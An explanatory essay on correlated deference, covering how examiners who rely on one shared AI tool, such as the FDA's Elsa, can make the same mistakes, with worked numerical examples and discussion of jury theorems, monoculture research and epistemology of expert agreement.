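# When many examiners defer to the same AI tool: shared errors and the limits of oversight

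## How examiners came to share one AI tool, and why their errors might align

Examiners are people who check the conduct, claims or work of others for an institution, such as food inspectors, auditors, bank examiners, drug reviewers and caseworkers in a benefits office. In the mid-2020s, some of their institutions began to give every examiner the same AI tool to read files, summarise evidence and suggest where to look first. If most examiners accept the tool's output without checking it, they will make mistakes on the same cases. This pattern, called *correlated deference*, does not necessarily mean that they make more mistakes than before.

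Where the errors fall matters because institutions expect individual examiners to err and so put their work through several layers of review. A supervisor or second reviewer reads the file before a finding goes out. A quality unit rechecks a sample of finished cases. The firm or person examined can appeal, first to a more senior official and often then to a court. An outside auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office for US federal agencies, reviews the institution's record over years.

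Each layer of review has gaps. The second reviewer usually works from the same file as the first, and the quality sample covers a small share of cases. People appeal only when they have a reason to complain, and a factory that passed an inspection it should have failed has none. Outside auditors arrive late. The layers still catch many errors, largely because the people in them tend to make different mistakes.

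### The terms, in one cannery

Suppose a food agency gives its inspectors a tool that reads a cannery's temperature logs and marks each batch "safe" or "suspect". An inspector who copies "safe" into the report without opening the log is showing *deference*, which means accepting a tool's finding without checking it independently. An inspector who notices a broken thermometer on the cannery wall but still files the tool's "safe" is showing *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Deference can be reasonable when the tool is good and time is limited, but automation bias is harder to defend because the inspector already had contrary evidence.

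*Random error* varies from case to case and tends to cancel out. A tired inspector misreads a column in one direction, and a colleague misreads another in the opposite direction. These errors cancel in the agency's totals, but that doesn't help anyone who eats from a misread batch. *Systematic error* goes in the same direction on every case of a given kind. If the tool mistakes Fahrenheit figures for Celsius, it will pass every undercooked batch from canneries that keep their logs in Fahrenheit. Those canneries are the tool's *blind class*, the kind of case on which it consistently fails.

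*Drift* is a change over time in a tool's behaviour or accuracy, caused by an update or a change in the cases it is given. For example, a tool might flag a gap in the logs all winter, then stop flagging it after a spring update.

*Error correlation* is how much more often two reviewers fail on the same case than they would if their failures were unrelated. Suppose an inspector and a second reviewer each miss one violation in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one violation in a hundred gets past both, but that rises to one in ten if both follow the tool and miss exactly the same violations. The *escape rate*, the share of real violations that every layer of review misses, is then ten times higher, even though each person's own miss rate hasn't changed.

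### The FDA's Elsa

The best-documented shared tool is Elsa, the internal assistant of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices and inspects the plants that make drugs and food. Elsa runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to requests. The FDA opened it to employees "from scientific reviewers to investigators" on 2 June 2025, and said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and identify high-priority inspection targets. According to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, staff in different parts of the agency had already tested AI tools before officials decided to "democratize" them.

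FDA staff took up Elsa quickly. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, said about 6,000 staff used it each week in the first month, RAPS reported. By 1 December 2025, more than 70% of staff were using it voluntarily, according to internal figures published by the FDA (2025). In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a congressional committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools of some kind, according to *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. These figures count users but don't show how often they accept an answer without checking it. The best evidence on that comes from experiments in other settings.

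Staff reported errors from the first week. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, interviewed two senior officials who had asked Elsa who ran the FDA. It named Robert Califf, who had already left, because the model's knowledge stopped at April 2024. This systematic error was harmless, but a doubtful user who asked a colleague to try the same question would probably have got the same wrong name and might have taken it as confirmation. A reviewer in the same article had a better experience after uploading test reports and questioning Elsa about them. The reviewer checked the responses and found two minor mistakes.

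Worse reports followed in July. According to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025), three employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, replied that CNN had mischaracterised the agency's information and relied on people who had never used the current version. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, another reviewer described Elsa quoting FDA guidance documents that did not exist. The quotations were believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for the documents.

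An invented document is one of the easier errors to catch, because anyone who looks for it fails to find it. A missing study or a consistent bias in how the tool weighs evidence is harder to catch, because the reader has nothing to look for. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) recounts a warning about this kind of bias from Steven Musser, a senior FDA food official, at a conference in May 2026. Musser said an AI tool may report that a hundred papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without judging which papers were any good. The report also notes that outputs can vary from one query to the next. Some of Elsa's errors are therefore random, and two reviewers who ask it the same question may not get the same mistake.

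### What Elsa does and does not decide

The FDA has consistently said that people make the decisions. Elsa carries disclaimers, which Al-Faruque quotes, that it is not a "decision maker" and that users must verify its responses. When the agency added AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task) in December 2025, a spokesperson said that staff review and validate all AI outputs before using them in an official action, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*. Officials repeated in May 2026 that AI currently makes no regulatory decisions, though Hogan Lovells notes that they would not rule out letting it do so in the future.

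Inspectors also don't rely on the tool while they walk through a plant. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Musser did not see how they would, since an inspector would find it difficult to take in the information during a visit. The FDA uses AI for inspection work before and after the visit, to look for suspicious patterns in imports and to help pick low-risk facilities for a pilot of one-day inspections. Turow also reports that officials acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about promotional material.

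In the one-day pilot, the tool's output affects how much evidence inspectors later collect. If the tool wrongly rates a plant as low-risk, the plant gets a shorter visit, and the inspector is less likely to see evidence that contradicts the rating.

Much also depends on the promise that staff verify everything. Walsh told the RAPS reporter's audience in 2025 that little could leave the FDA without being "reviewed by a lot of eyes". Having many reviewers is a good defence against random error, but it works against systematic error only if some of them look at something other than the tool's output. The FDA's own plans make this less certain. Its list of jobs for the December agents includes both pre-market reviews and "review validation", so AI may help with a piece of work and then with the check on it. The agency did say the agents draw on various AI models, so the two jobs could go to different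 ones.

### Version 4.0 and a change of model

On 6 May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 to all staff and announced that it had merged more than 40 data sources into one platform, called HALO, which it was beginning to connect to Elsa. Until then a reviewer chose the documents and uploaded them. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," Walsh said. Reviewers who chose the documents knew which ones Elsa was using, but those who query the whole archive see only what the system retrieves, and a retrieval failure can keep the same file from every reviewer who needs it. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that such errors can spread along the review pipeline, and doubts that the agency will always have the people to catch them, after it lost about 3,500 employees in April 2025 and rehired only some. Reviewers do not share all the data, since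 HALO, according to FDA officials, keeps it segmented by centre, the agency's term for its divisions for drugs, food, devices and so on.

By then Elsa's underlying model had also changed. Elsa first ran on Anthropic's model Claude. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, staff then saw a banner on an internal FDA site saying that Google's Gemini would be Elsa's "primary model going forward", with both models available for the moment. A federal court paused the president's order on 26 March, and the government's purchasing agency, the GSA (2026), restored Anthropic's products to its own services. But Athni, writing at the end of May, reports that the FDA had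 moved Elsa from Claude to Gemini.

That sequence changed the tool for every user at once, though nothing in it had to do with which model reads a toxicology report better. When one inspector retires, the agency's overall pattern of mistakes hardly changes. But a new model may have a different blind class from the old one, and everyone who defers to it acquires that blind class in the same week.

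In *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, Chew and Yang (2026), two lawyers who advise on the technology, explain why the switch affects more than the model. Elsa retrieves passages from FDA document stores and passes them to the model inside prepared instructions, and its builders had tuned all of that to Claude's behaviour. Chew and Yang argue that the FDA would have to rework and revalidate the whole chain, and that an application under review during the change could end up with inconsistent AI analysis in its official record. An FDA employee told NOTUS that reviewers had also spent a year in training on how to write requests to Claude. Anything they learned about where Claude tended to make mistakes may not apply to Gemini.

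The FDA has a way to notice such a shift. Turow describes REN Bench, an automated framework that tests language models' outputs against the agency's own datasets. Whether such tests catch drift depends on what the datasets contain.

Several of the officials behind Elsa, Walsh among them, had left by July 2026. The acting commissioner still called AI a top priority, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

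### Other regulators

Financial supervisors are moving the same way, under pressure from their workload. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, is preparing to take on about 60,000 more businesses for anti-money-laundering supervision. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day. "Exploring" is weaker than the headline's "build", and Rathi described the agents as working alongside supervisors' judgement. Even so, the agents would have a good deal of influence over what supervisors look at. In the euro area, supervisors at different institutions already share AI tools. ECB Watch's *AI Principles*, a blog post, describes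 tools in use across the system that joins the European Central Bank's supervisors with their national counterparts.

### Where the worry comes from

The concern about many people relying on one algorithm is older than these tools. Such reliance is usually called *algorithmic monoculture*, a term borrowed from farming, where a region that plants a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled the idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* and showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock comparable to a crop disease.

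In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, one after the other. Each firm can rank the applicants with a common algorithm or with its own human evaluator, and both methods make errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some conditions, the algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator and each firm does best to adopt it whatever the other does, yet together they make worse hires than if both had kept their evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next applicant on the same list, with the same errors, instead of using an independent ranking of the applicants who remain.

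The theorem shows that a tool's accuracy for one user does not determine how well a group will do with it. That caution applies to examiners too, although the theorem itself does not apply directly, because inspectors do not compete for a limited supply of factories. If sharing a tool does make examiners worse as a group, it would be because reviewers who rely on the same tool no longer take a fresh look at the case.

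The argument about examiners therefore joins two separate bodies of research. Research on automation bias, much of it from aviation and medicine, examines how people respond to a machine's advice. Research on monoculture examines what happens when many decisions have a common source, and often assumes that people follow the algorithm. Correlated deference requires both that individual examiners defer to the tool and that their shared reliance on it aligns their errors, within an institution that also has supervisors, appeals and auditors. Few studies have directly compared whole inspectorates before and after they adopt one tool, so most of the evidence has to come from models, experiments on individuals and failures in neighbouring fields.

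Few people would deny that a shared tool will sometimes be wrong and that its errors will then be widespread, but they disagree about whether anyone would notice. A consistently skewed finding might persist for years because every reviewer who could object has consulted the same tool. It might also be found sooner than scattered human errors would be, because a single test of the tool can detect it, and a single correction could then remove it.

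## The case that shared deference hides errors

A shared mistake could go unnoticed even if the tool is good and the examiners are diligent. Suppose the tool is more accurate than most of the examiners who use it, and they know it. As they all come to trust it, they start to miss the same violations. A second examiner who also trusts the tool will rarely catch what the first one missed. Examiners also disagree less often, which their managers take as a sign that the work has improved. It has improved for most files, and this makes the remaining errors harder to suspect.

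Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, explain why trust follows accuracy with a model of voters and an opinion leader. Each voter has a private impression of which of two options is correct and also hears the leader's public opinion. Voters who know how often each source is right do best to follow the more accurate one when the two conflict. Voters who are each right 70% of the time should therefore all follow a leader who is right 80% of the time, and their private impressions then have no effect on the result. If the leader were right only 60% of the time, they would all vote on their own impressions.

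Examiners rarely know a tool's accuracy this precisely, but they notice its obvious mistakes. FDA employees who had seen Elsa make up studies had good reason to check the next study it cited. A tool with fewer and more plausible errors would give them less reason to check, so the argument gets stronger as tools improve.

### Two readers and 500 violations

An example with invented numbers shows how two examiners can each do better individually but worse as a pair. An agency has 10,000 files, of which 500 contain a violation. Both examiners read every file, and the agency acts if either of them flags it. Without a tool, each examiner misses 20% of the violations, and their misses are unrelated, so 4% of the violations, or 20, escape both.

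The agency then gives both examiners a tool that catches 90% of violations and wrongly clears the other 10%. Those 50 violations are its blind class. When the tool wrongly clears a file, each examiner accepts the all-clear 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the examiner reads the file properly and misses the violation 20% of the time, as before. Each examiner therefore misses 92% of the blind class, but only 2% of the 450 violations that the tool catches.

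| Violations, out of 500 | Without the tool | With the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by a given reader | 100 (20%) | 55 (11%) |
| Missed by both readers | 20 (4%) | about 42 (8.5%) |
| Caught by only one reader | 160 (32%) | 25 (5%) |
| Caught by both readers | 320 (64%) | about 433 (86.5%) |

Each examiner now misses little more than half as many violations as before, yet twice as many get past both examiners. Nearly all of these are in the blind class, where each examiner misses 92% of violations. The second examiner therefore catches only 8% of what the first misses, and about 85% get past both. Without the tool, two of the 50 violations in this class would have escaped, and with it about 42 do. Among the other 450 violations, the number that escape falls from 18 to fewer than one.

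If the blind class in the example were small enough, the pair would do better with the tool than without it. The example also favors unaided examiners by assuming that their misses are unrelated. Real examiners have often had the same training and find the same violations hard to spot. If their misses had a correlation of just 0.1, 28 violations would escape without the tool instead of 20. However, the example favors the tool by assuming that the two examiners decide separately whether to accept a wrong all-clear. If the tool's explanation always persuaded both or neither, about 45 would escape with the tool. The example leaves out false alarms on the 9,500 clean files.

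Zietsman (2026) found shared failures of this kind among AI tools that review computer code. In a small test, four AI reviewers each examined five short programs with planted errors, five times per program. One program broke a medical coding rule that the code for an injury's external cause cannot be the main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed this every time, so a manager would have seen twenty reviews that didn't mention the real fault. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and one reviewer, Claude, asserted in all five runs that the swapped figures were the correct rule. An examiner who did not know the rule might have accepted this confident explanation. Zietsman picked obscure rules in order to find shared failures, so the test shows that they occur but not how common they are.

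### When agreement looks like quality

The agency in the example does not know there are 500 violations. It sees only what its readers flag and where they disagree. Their agreement on violations rises from 68% to 95%, and the number of violations that one reader flags and the other passes falls from 160 to 25. Only about seven of those 25 come from the blind class, so a supervisor who looked into every dispute would have about seven chances to notice the pattern, mixed in with about 18 ordinary slips.

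A more careful agency might use the overlap between two readers' findings to estimate how many violations they miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Without the tool, each reader finds 400 violations, and both find 320 of the same ones. That suggests a catch rate of 80% and a total of 500, which is correct. With the tool, each reader finds 445, and about 433 of these are found by both. The apparent catch rate is 97% and the estimated total is 458, almost exactly the number the two readers have already found together. The agency would conclude that it had missed practically nothing, when it had missed 42. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the readers' misses are independent, and readers who defer to the same tool tend to miss the same violations.

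Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, got a similar result from a simulation in which one AI agent proposes an answer and three others review it. Each agent is right 90% of the time on its own, with a slight tendency to err together. Wang varied how often the reviewers copied the proposal instead of giving their own judgement. As copying rose from 0% to 80% of the time, unanimous agreement rose from 69.1% to 91.2%, and the error rate of the majority decision rose from 3.52% to 9.64%. The proposer alone has an error rate of 10%, so the three reviewers were adding very little. When the proposal was wrong, all three approved it 59.6% of the time, up from 10.1% with no copying. Hiding the proposal until the reviewers had voted kept the error rate at 3.52%.

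Wang programmed the simulated reviewers to copy good and bad proposals equally often, and real reviewers may be more selective. But the simulation also revealed a problem that better reviewers would not remove. With one proposer and one reviewer, Wang found that a pair who often make the same error without copying can leave exactly the same record as a pair who make unrelated errors but often copy. An agency that has only its finished files therefore cannot tell which problem it has. Hiding the proposal from the reviewer would stop the copying but not the shared errors.

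Unanimity can mislead for the same reason. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. They also show how much dissent to expect from independent advisers. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent in about 61% of cases. They call a shortfall from the expected level a "dissent deficit", and treat it as evidence of dependence after allowing for easy questions and differences in ability.

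In the two-reader example, independent readers who each missed 11% of violations would disagree on about 98 of them, but the actual readers disagree on 25. An agency could spot that gap if it knew the 11% miss rate. It cannot learn that rate from the readers' own findings, which make it look as if they miss only 3%.

### Counting 200 examiners as one

Statisticians have a simple way to express how much a group loses when its members err together. For *n* reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of *r* between pairs, the effective number of independent reviewers is

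n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number is *n* when *r* is 0, and 1 when *r* is 1, however large the group. In the two-reader example, *r* is the difference between the rate at which both readers miss a violation (0.085) and the rate expected if their misses were unrelated (0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121), divided by the largest value that difference could take (0.11 × 0.89 = 0.0979). This gives about 0.74. An agency with 200 such examiners has an effective number of 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.74), or about 1.3. Hiring more would hardly change that, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is also about 1.3.

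The formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, measures how much a group gains from averaging. The average error of many people varies less from case to case than one person's error does, because some err where others do not. An effective number of 1.3 means that the average error of the 200 examiners varies as much as the average error of 1.3 people whose errors are unrelated.

Two hundred examiners can still catch more violations than 1.3 examiners would. If all 200 read the same blind-class file and each has an 8% chance of catching the violation, about 16 of them probably will. If the agency reopens a file whenever anyone objects, it will almost certainly find the violation. If it goes with the majority, it will almost certainly miss it, since about 184 examiners will have passed the file. Shared deference therefore does much more damage when an institution follows the majority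 than when it investigates objections. Even when one objection is enough to reopen a file, though, the agency would need eleven readers with the tool to let through as few violations as two readers without it.

Studies of AI models used as judges show how the formula behaves on real data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human annotators also shared errors, but less. Kohli put their effective number between about 4 and 6 on the study's three sets of questions.

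A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations had an effective number of only about 2.6 but still beat every one of its members. Kohli's panel, by contrast, was barely better than its best member on one set of questions and worse on the other two. The mistake is to base confidence on the headcount. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only 3.51 judges' worth of evidence even when they were unanimous, and a test that treated their votes as independent made the conclusions look more certain than they were.

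### Juries that see the same evidence

The trust that institutions place in having several people judge the same question has a mathematical basis in the *jury theorem* of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The theorem applies to a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently, so that learning that one member was right does not change the probability that another was. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its probability of being correct approaches certainty.

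A majority can be much more accurate than its individual voters when their errors are independent. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that if three voters are each right two-thirds of the time, the majority is right 74% of the time. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. Independent voters tend to make errors in different cases, so their errors seldom add up to a majority.

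Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries do not meet the independence condition, however honest and separate the jurors are, because all jurors rely on the same body of evidence about a crime they did not observe. In their model, jurors differ only in how they interpret that evidence. The ideal interpretation is the verdict a perfect reasoner would reach from the evidence without knowing the truth. Given the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to reach that verdict, independently of the others.

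Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, its majority verdict converges on the ideal interpretation of the evidence, which is correct only if the evidence is not misleading. In the 2002 version of their paper, they give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows onto a crime scene. Every juror may reason well about the hair and still convict. The group's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

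Suppose the evidence points to the correct verdict in 90% of cases and each juror interprets it ideally 80% of the time. Under Condorcet's assumptions, eleven jurors who were each right 80% of the time would reach the correct verdict almost 99% of the time. With shared evidence, they reach it about 89% of the time, and a thousand jurors would only raise that to 90%. In the 10% of cases where the evidence is misleading, adding jurors makes a correct verdict less likely, because a larger jury is more likely to interpret the evidence ideally and so reach the wrong verdict.

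Examiners had this problem before AI, since a second reviewer usually works from the same file as the first. A shared tool can lower the limit on their joint accuracy. If both reviewers read the tool's summary instead of the file, their joint accuracy cannot exceed the reliability of the summary, and their skill in interpreting it won't help with anything the tool left out. A tool can also raise this limit by finding relevant documents that neither reviewer would have had time to look for.

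Examiners can also gather their own evidence, which courts forbid jurors to do. An inspector who doubts a temperature log, for example, can go back to the cannery with a thermometer. Dietrich and List's ceiling applies as long as nobody gathers new evidence, and a tool that leaves examiners with fewer doubts will also give them fewer reasons to gather it.

### What a follower's agreement is worth

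The philosopher Alvin Goldman reached a similar conclusion by considering a layperson who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, and who might count how many other experts are on each side. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) supposes that one of the two is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, but Goldman shows that counting them adds nothing to the evidence.

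The proof uses Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. One expert's opinion supports a claim to the extent that the expert is more likely to hold it if the claim is true than if it is false. A second person's agreement multiplies that support by the probability that they would agree if the expert is right, divided by the probability that they would agree if the expert is wrong. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so this ratio is 1 and the support does not change.

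A follower who goes along with the expert only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if the rate is the same whether the expert is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An examiner who rejects one in five of the tool's findings may look independent to a manager, but the rejections help only if the examiner rejects wrong findings more often than correct ones.

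Goldman's ratio can be calculated for a file that the tool has cleared in the two-reader example, assuming that readers never flag a clean file by mistake. A reader with the tool passes every such file that is clean and 92% of those that contain a violation, so the reader's agreement multiplies the odds that the file is clean by 1/0.92, or about 1.09. A reader who has not seen the tool's output, and finds these violations no harder to detect than others, would pass only 20% of the bad files, so that reader's agreement multiplies the odds by five. Both readers sign the same form, which does not show whether they saw the tool's output.

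Goldman allows that a second opinion can add evidence in two ways. The second person may reach the conclusion by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does. Or they may start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the expert had not considered, and agree only after answering them. An examiner who reads the tool's explanation and then tests it against the file is doing the latter.

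Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, based an objection on this kind of case in 2013. Barnett explains it in *Belief Dependence* with a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from his classmate Beth. If Chad double-checked the answer before copying it, his agreement counts for something, even though he got the answer from her. The same is true if he only made sure that Beth was generally reliable, because an onlooker then has more reason to trust her. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and argues that it adds support, so the number of people who agree does matter, provided that they are thinking. If Chad copied without thinking, he was being irrational, and Lackey holds that he no longer counts as Beth's equal.

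Applied to examiners, Lackey's argument means that 200 people who have each tried a tool and come to trust it are better evidence for its reliability than one such person. That seems right, but their trust is evidence about the tool's overall reliability. In the two-reader example, nine violations in ten lie outside the blind class, so an examiner who tries the tool on a handful of cases will probably see it do well. The examiner then also trusts the tool on the blind class, where it always fails.

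Barnett replies to Lackey that thoughtful people who agree can still count as only one opinion. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, and one woman, Dawn, judges by how they move their heads. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone has equally good reasons for trusting their own. When a chicken walks past, the millions judge it male and Dawn judges it female. Barnett argues that if nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female. Nobody is irrational, but the millions add nothing to one another, because anyone who knew one of their answers could have predicted the rest. Barnett proposes as a general test that agreement is worth only one opinion if it could have been predicted with certainty.

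By that test, an inspector who used a different method and disagrees with all the others deserves about as much weight as they do together, if the two methods are equally accurate. Few institutions would treat a lone objector that way. But examiners do not apply a tool as uniformly as Barnett's imaginary people apply their method. Some will open the file, and their agreement carries some weight to the extent that nobody can predict who will do so or what they will find. Lackey and Barnett are closer here than they appear, because Barnett sympathises with the view that someone who checks before copying has become partly independent. For examiners, the remaining question between them is how often people check and whether their checks catch the tool's errors.

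### Can a good guide improve the group?

Estlund offers the most direct challenge to the idea that a shared influence must ruin a group's judgement. The jury theorem requires only that whether one person is right be statistically independent of whether another is, and Estlund shows that people can meet this condition even when they listen to the same leader.

In Estlund's example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are right 60% of the time. Both voters are right in 36% of cases (60% of 60%), the same rate as if their votes were independent. Estlund compares this with a case in which the voters agree with the leader only as often as chance would produce and are right only 55% of the time. Deference has made each voter more accurate and left their errors unrelated, so the jury theorem still applies and a large group of such voters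 would be more accurate too.

The example shows that a whole agency's use of one tool does not by itself imply correlated errors. But Estlund notes that voters who always follow a fallible leader violate independence. Voters who side with the leader more than half the time can be independent only if they are right at least as often as they side with the leader. This requires them to "add some wisdom" by choosing well when to disagree. Estlund imagines a reader who follows a newspaper's editorials seven times in ten and can detect the paper's blind spots. A reader who picked the three disagreements at random would not meet the condition.

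The examiners in the two-reader example fail Estlund's test. On files with violations, they agree with the tool 97.4% of the time and are right 89% of the time. If they had rejected 2.6% of its verdicts at random, they would have been right 88% of the time. Their choice of when to disagree therefore improves on chance by only about one percentage point, and they are still slightly less accurate on these files than the tool alone, which is right 90% of the time. To pass the test, they would have to disagree with the tool more often, and mainly when it is wrong.

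Cato and Inoue add that a good leader makes this condition harder to meet, because people follow good leaders more often. They consider voters who are right 55% of the time on their own but sometimes adopt the leader's view. If a leader is right 60% of the time and voters follow 5% of the time, slightly more than half of the voters are still right when the leader is wrong, so a large enough group corrects the error. If the leader is right 80% of the time and voters follow 20% of the time, only 44% of the voters are right when the leader is wrong, and the majority goes wrong too. As the groups grow, the accuracy of the one with the better leader stays at the leader's 80%, while the one with the worse leader approaches certainty. This advantage appears only in large groups, and in a small one the better leader can still be the better choice.

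In this model, a majority of such weak voters begin to share the leader's errors once they follow the leader about 9% of the time. More capable people can defer more often before this happens. Examiners who would catch 80% of violations on their own could adopt the tool's verdict without thinking up to 37.5% of the time. In the two-reader example, the examiners do this 90% of the time.

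## The case for one common tool

In the two-reader example, the tool has a blind class of 10%, unaided examiners miss violations independently, and nobody repairs the tool. A defender of shared tools can accept the arithmetic but dispute all three assumptions. If the tool is good enough or the examiners are bad enough, an agency misses fewer violations with one common tool than with none. It may also find the remaining mistakes sooner.

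### How small the blind class has to be

Two readers who share the tool both miss a violation in its blind class about 84.6% of the time (0.92 × 0.92). They both miss any other violation 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). If the blind class makes up a share *b* of all violations, the escape rate is therefore

0.846b + 0.0004(1 − b).

Without the tool, the escape rate is 0.04. The two rates are equal when *b* is about 0.047, so the shared tool has the lower escape rate, even after a second review, if it is blind to less than about 4.7% of violations (23 of the 500).

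A tool helps a single reader if it cannot detect fewer than 20% of violations, the share the reader would miss alone. A second reader lowers that limit to 4.7%, and a third would lower it to about 1%, because readers who share a tool catch few of one another's misses. An agency that tests a tool on individual examiners may therefore approve one that makes its overall review worse. In this example, with two readers, any tool that cannot detect between 4.7% and 20% of violations would do this.

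The limit also moves with the example's other assumptions:

| Change to the example | The tool wins if its blind class is below |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| The tool's wrong all-clears persuade both readers or neither | 4.4% |
| Unaided readers' misses have a correlation of 0.1 | 6.6% |
| Readers accept half of the wrong all-clears instead of 90% | 11% |
| Each unaided reader misses 40% of violations instead of 20% | 18% |

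The result depends most on how well readers review without the tool. If each reader misses more than about 30% of violations unaided, even the tool with the 10% blind class is an improvement.

### How well people do without a tool

A court can grant a plaintiff a *default judgment* when the defendant never responds to the suit. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff usually have to spot faulty claims themselves. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. An average file has about 55 pages, so the attorneys have a little over four seconds per page.

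The researchers audited 188 cases in which debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts, had won default judgments. Three law students independently reread each file, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. By that standard, 4% of the cases had major defects and should have failed, for example because the debt was too old to sue over. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

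These errors leaned toward granting defective requests. The audit included 92 cases that the researchers had picked because the plaintiff had requested a default judgment, whatever the outcome. The court granted all 92 requests, including six with major defects. Six is a small number, but if the court usually misses defects at anywhere near that rate, it catches a far smaller share than the examiners in the two-reader example.

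Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant, based on a large language model, that recommends an answer on each legal requirement and quotes the supporting passages. After training 66 law students for 80 minutes, the researchers randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught 9 of the 11 defects that should have made a case fail, while unaided students caught 8. Of the 18 defects that should have reduced the award, students with the assistant caught 17 and unaided students caught 11.

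The students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students avoided. On one requirement, the debtor's address, they found 12 of 19 defects, one fewer than the unaided group. The gains from following good advice outweighed these losses. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the differences were not statistically significant. They seem to have chosen fairly well when to disagree with it. Estlund required this of people who follow a leader, and the examiners in the two-reader example mostly failed to do it.

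That is encouraging for the defender, but a single session with ten minutes per case is an easy test of vigilance. Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance may develop over weeks and months, and they plan a year-long study at the court. Their count of mistakes caught also combines false alarms with false all-clears, and only a false all-clear lets a defective case through. They scored readers one at a time, so the results don't show whether two readers with the assistant would miss the same defects.

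### What carries over from hiring

Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 hiring theorem, has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) draw mainly on hiring, where the best-known objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it rejects could be unable to find work anywhere.

They reply that losing one job means only that someone else ranked higher. The next employer chooses from the people who remain, so the runner-up gets the next job. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. They also doubt that sharing one makes employers more likely to shut out a whole ethnic group or gender. A single algorithm that ranks a group last would leave all its members jobless, but with many algorithms, a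 person can be jobless even if every algorithm ranks them second. Which danger is greater depends on how biased the available algorithms are.

Hedden and Raghavan also reject the complaint that a shared algorithm gives applicants too little control over their prospects. A decent algorithm responds to new qualifications, and a variety of algorithms mostly helps people who can send more applications. They take more seriously the opposite worry, that a single algorithm is easier to game. But an applicant who faces many algorithms can also pick one and game it.

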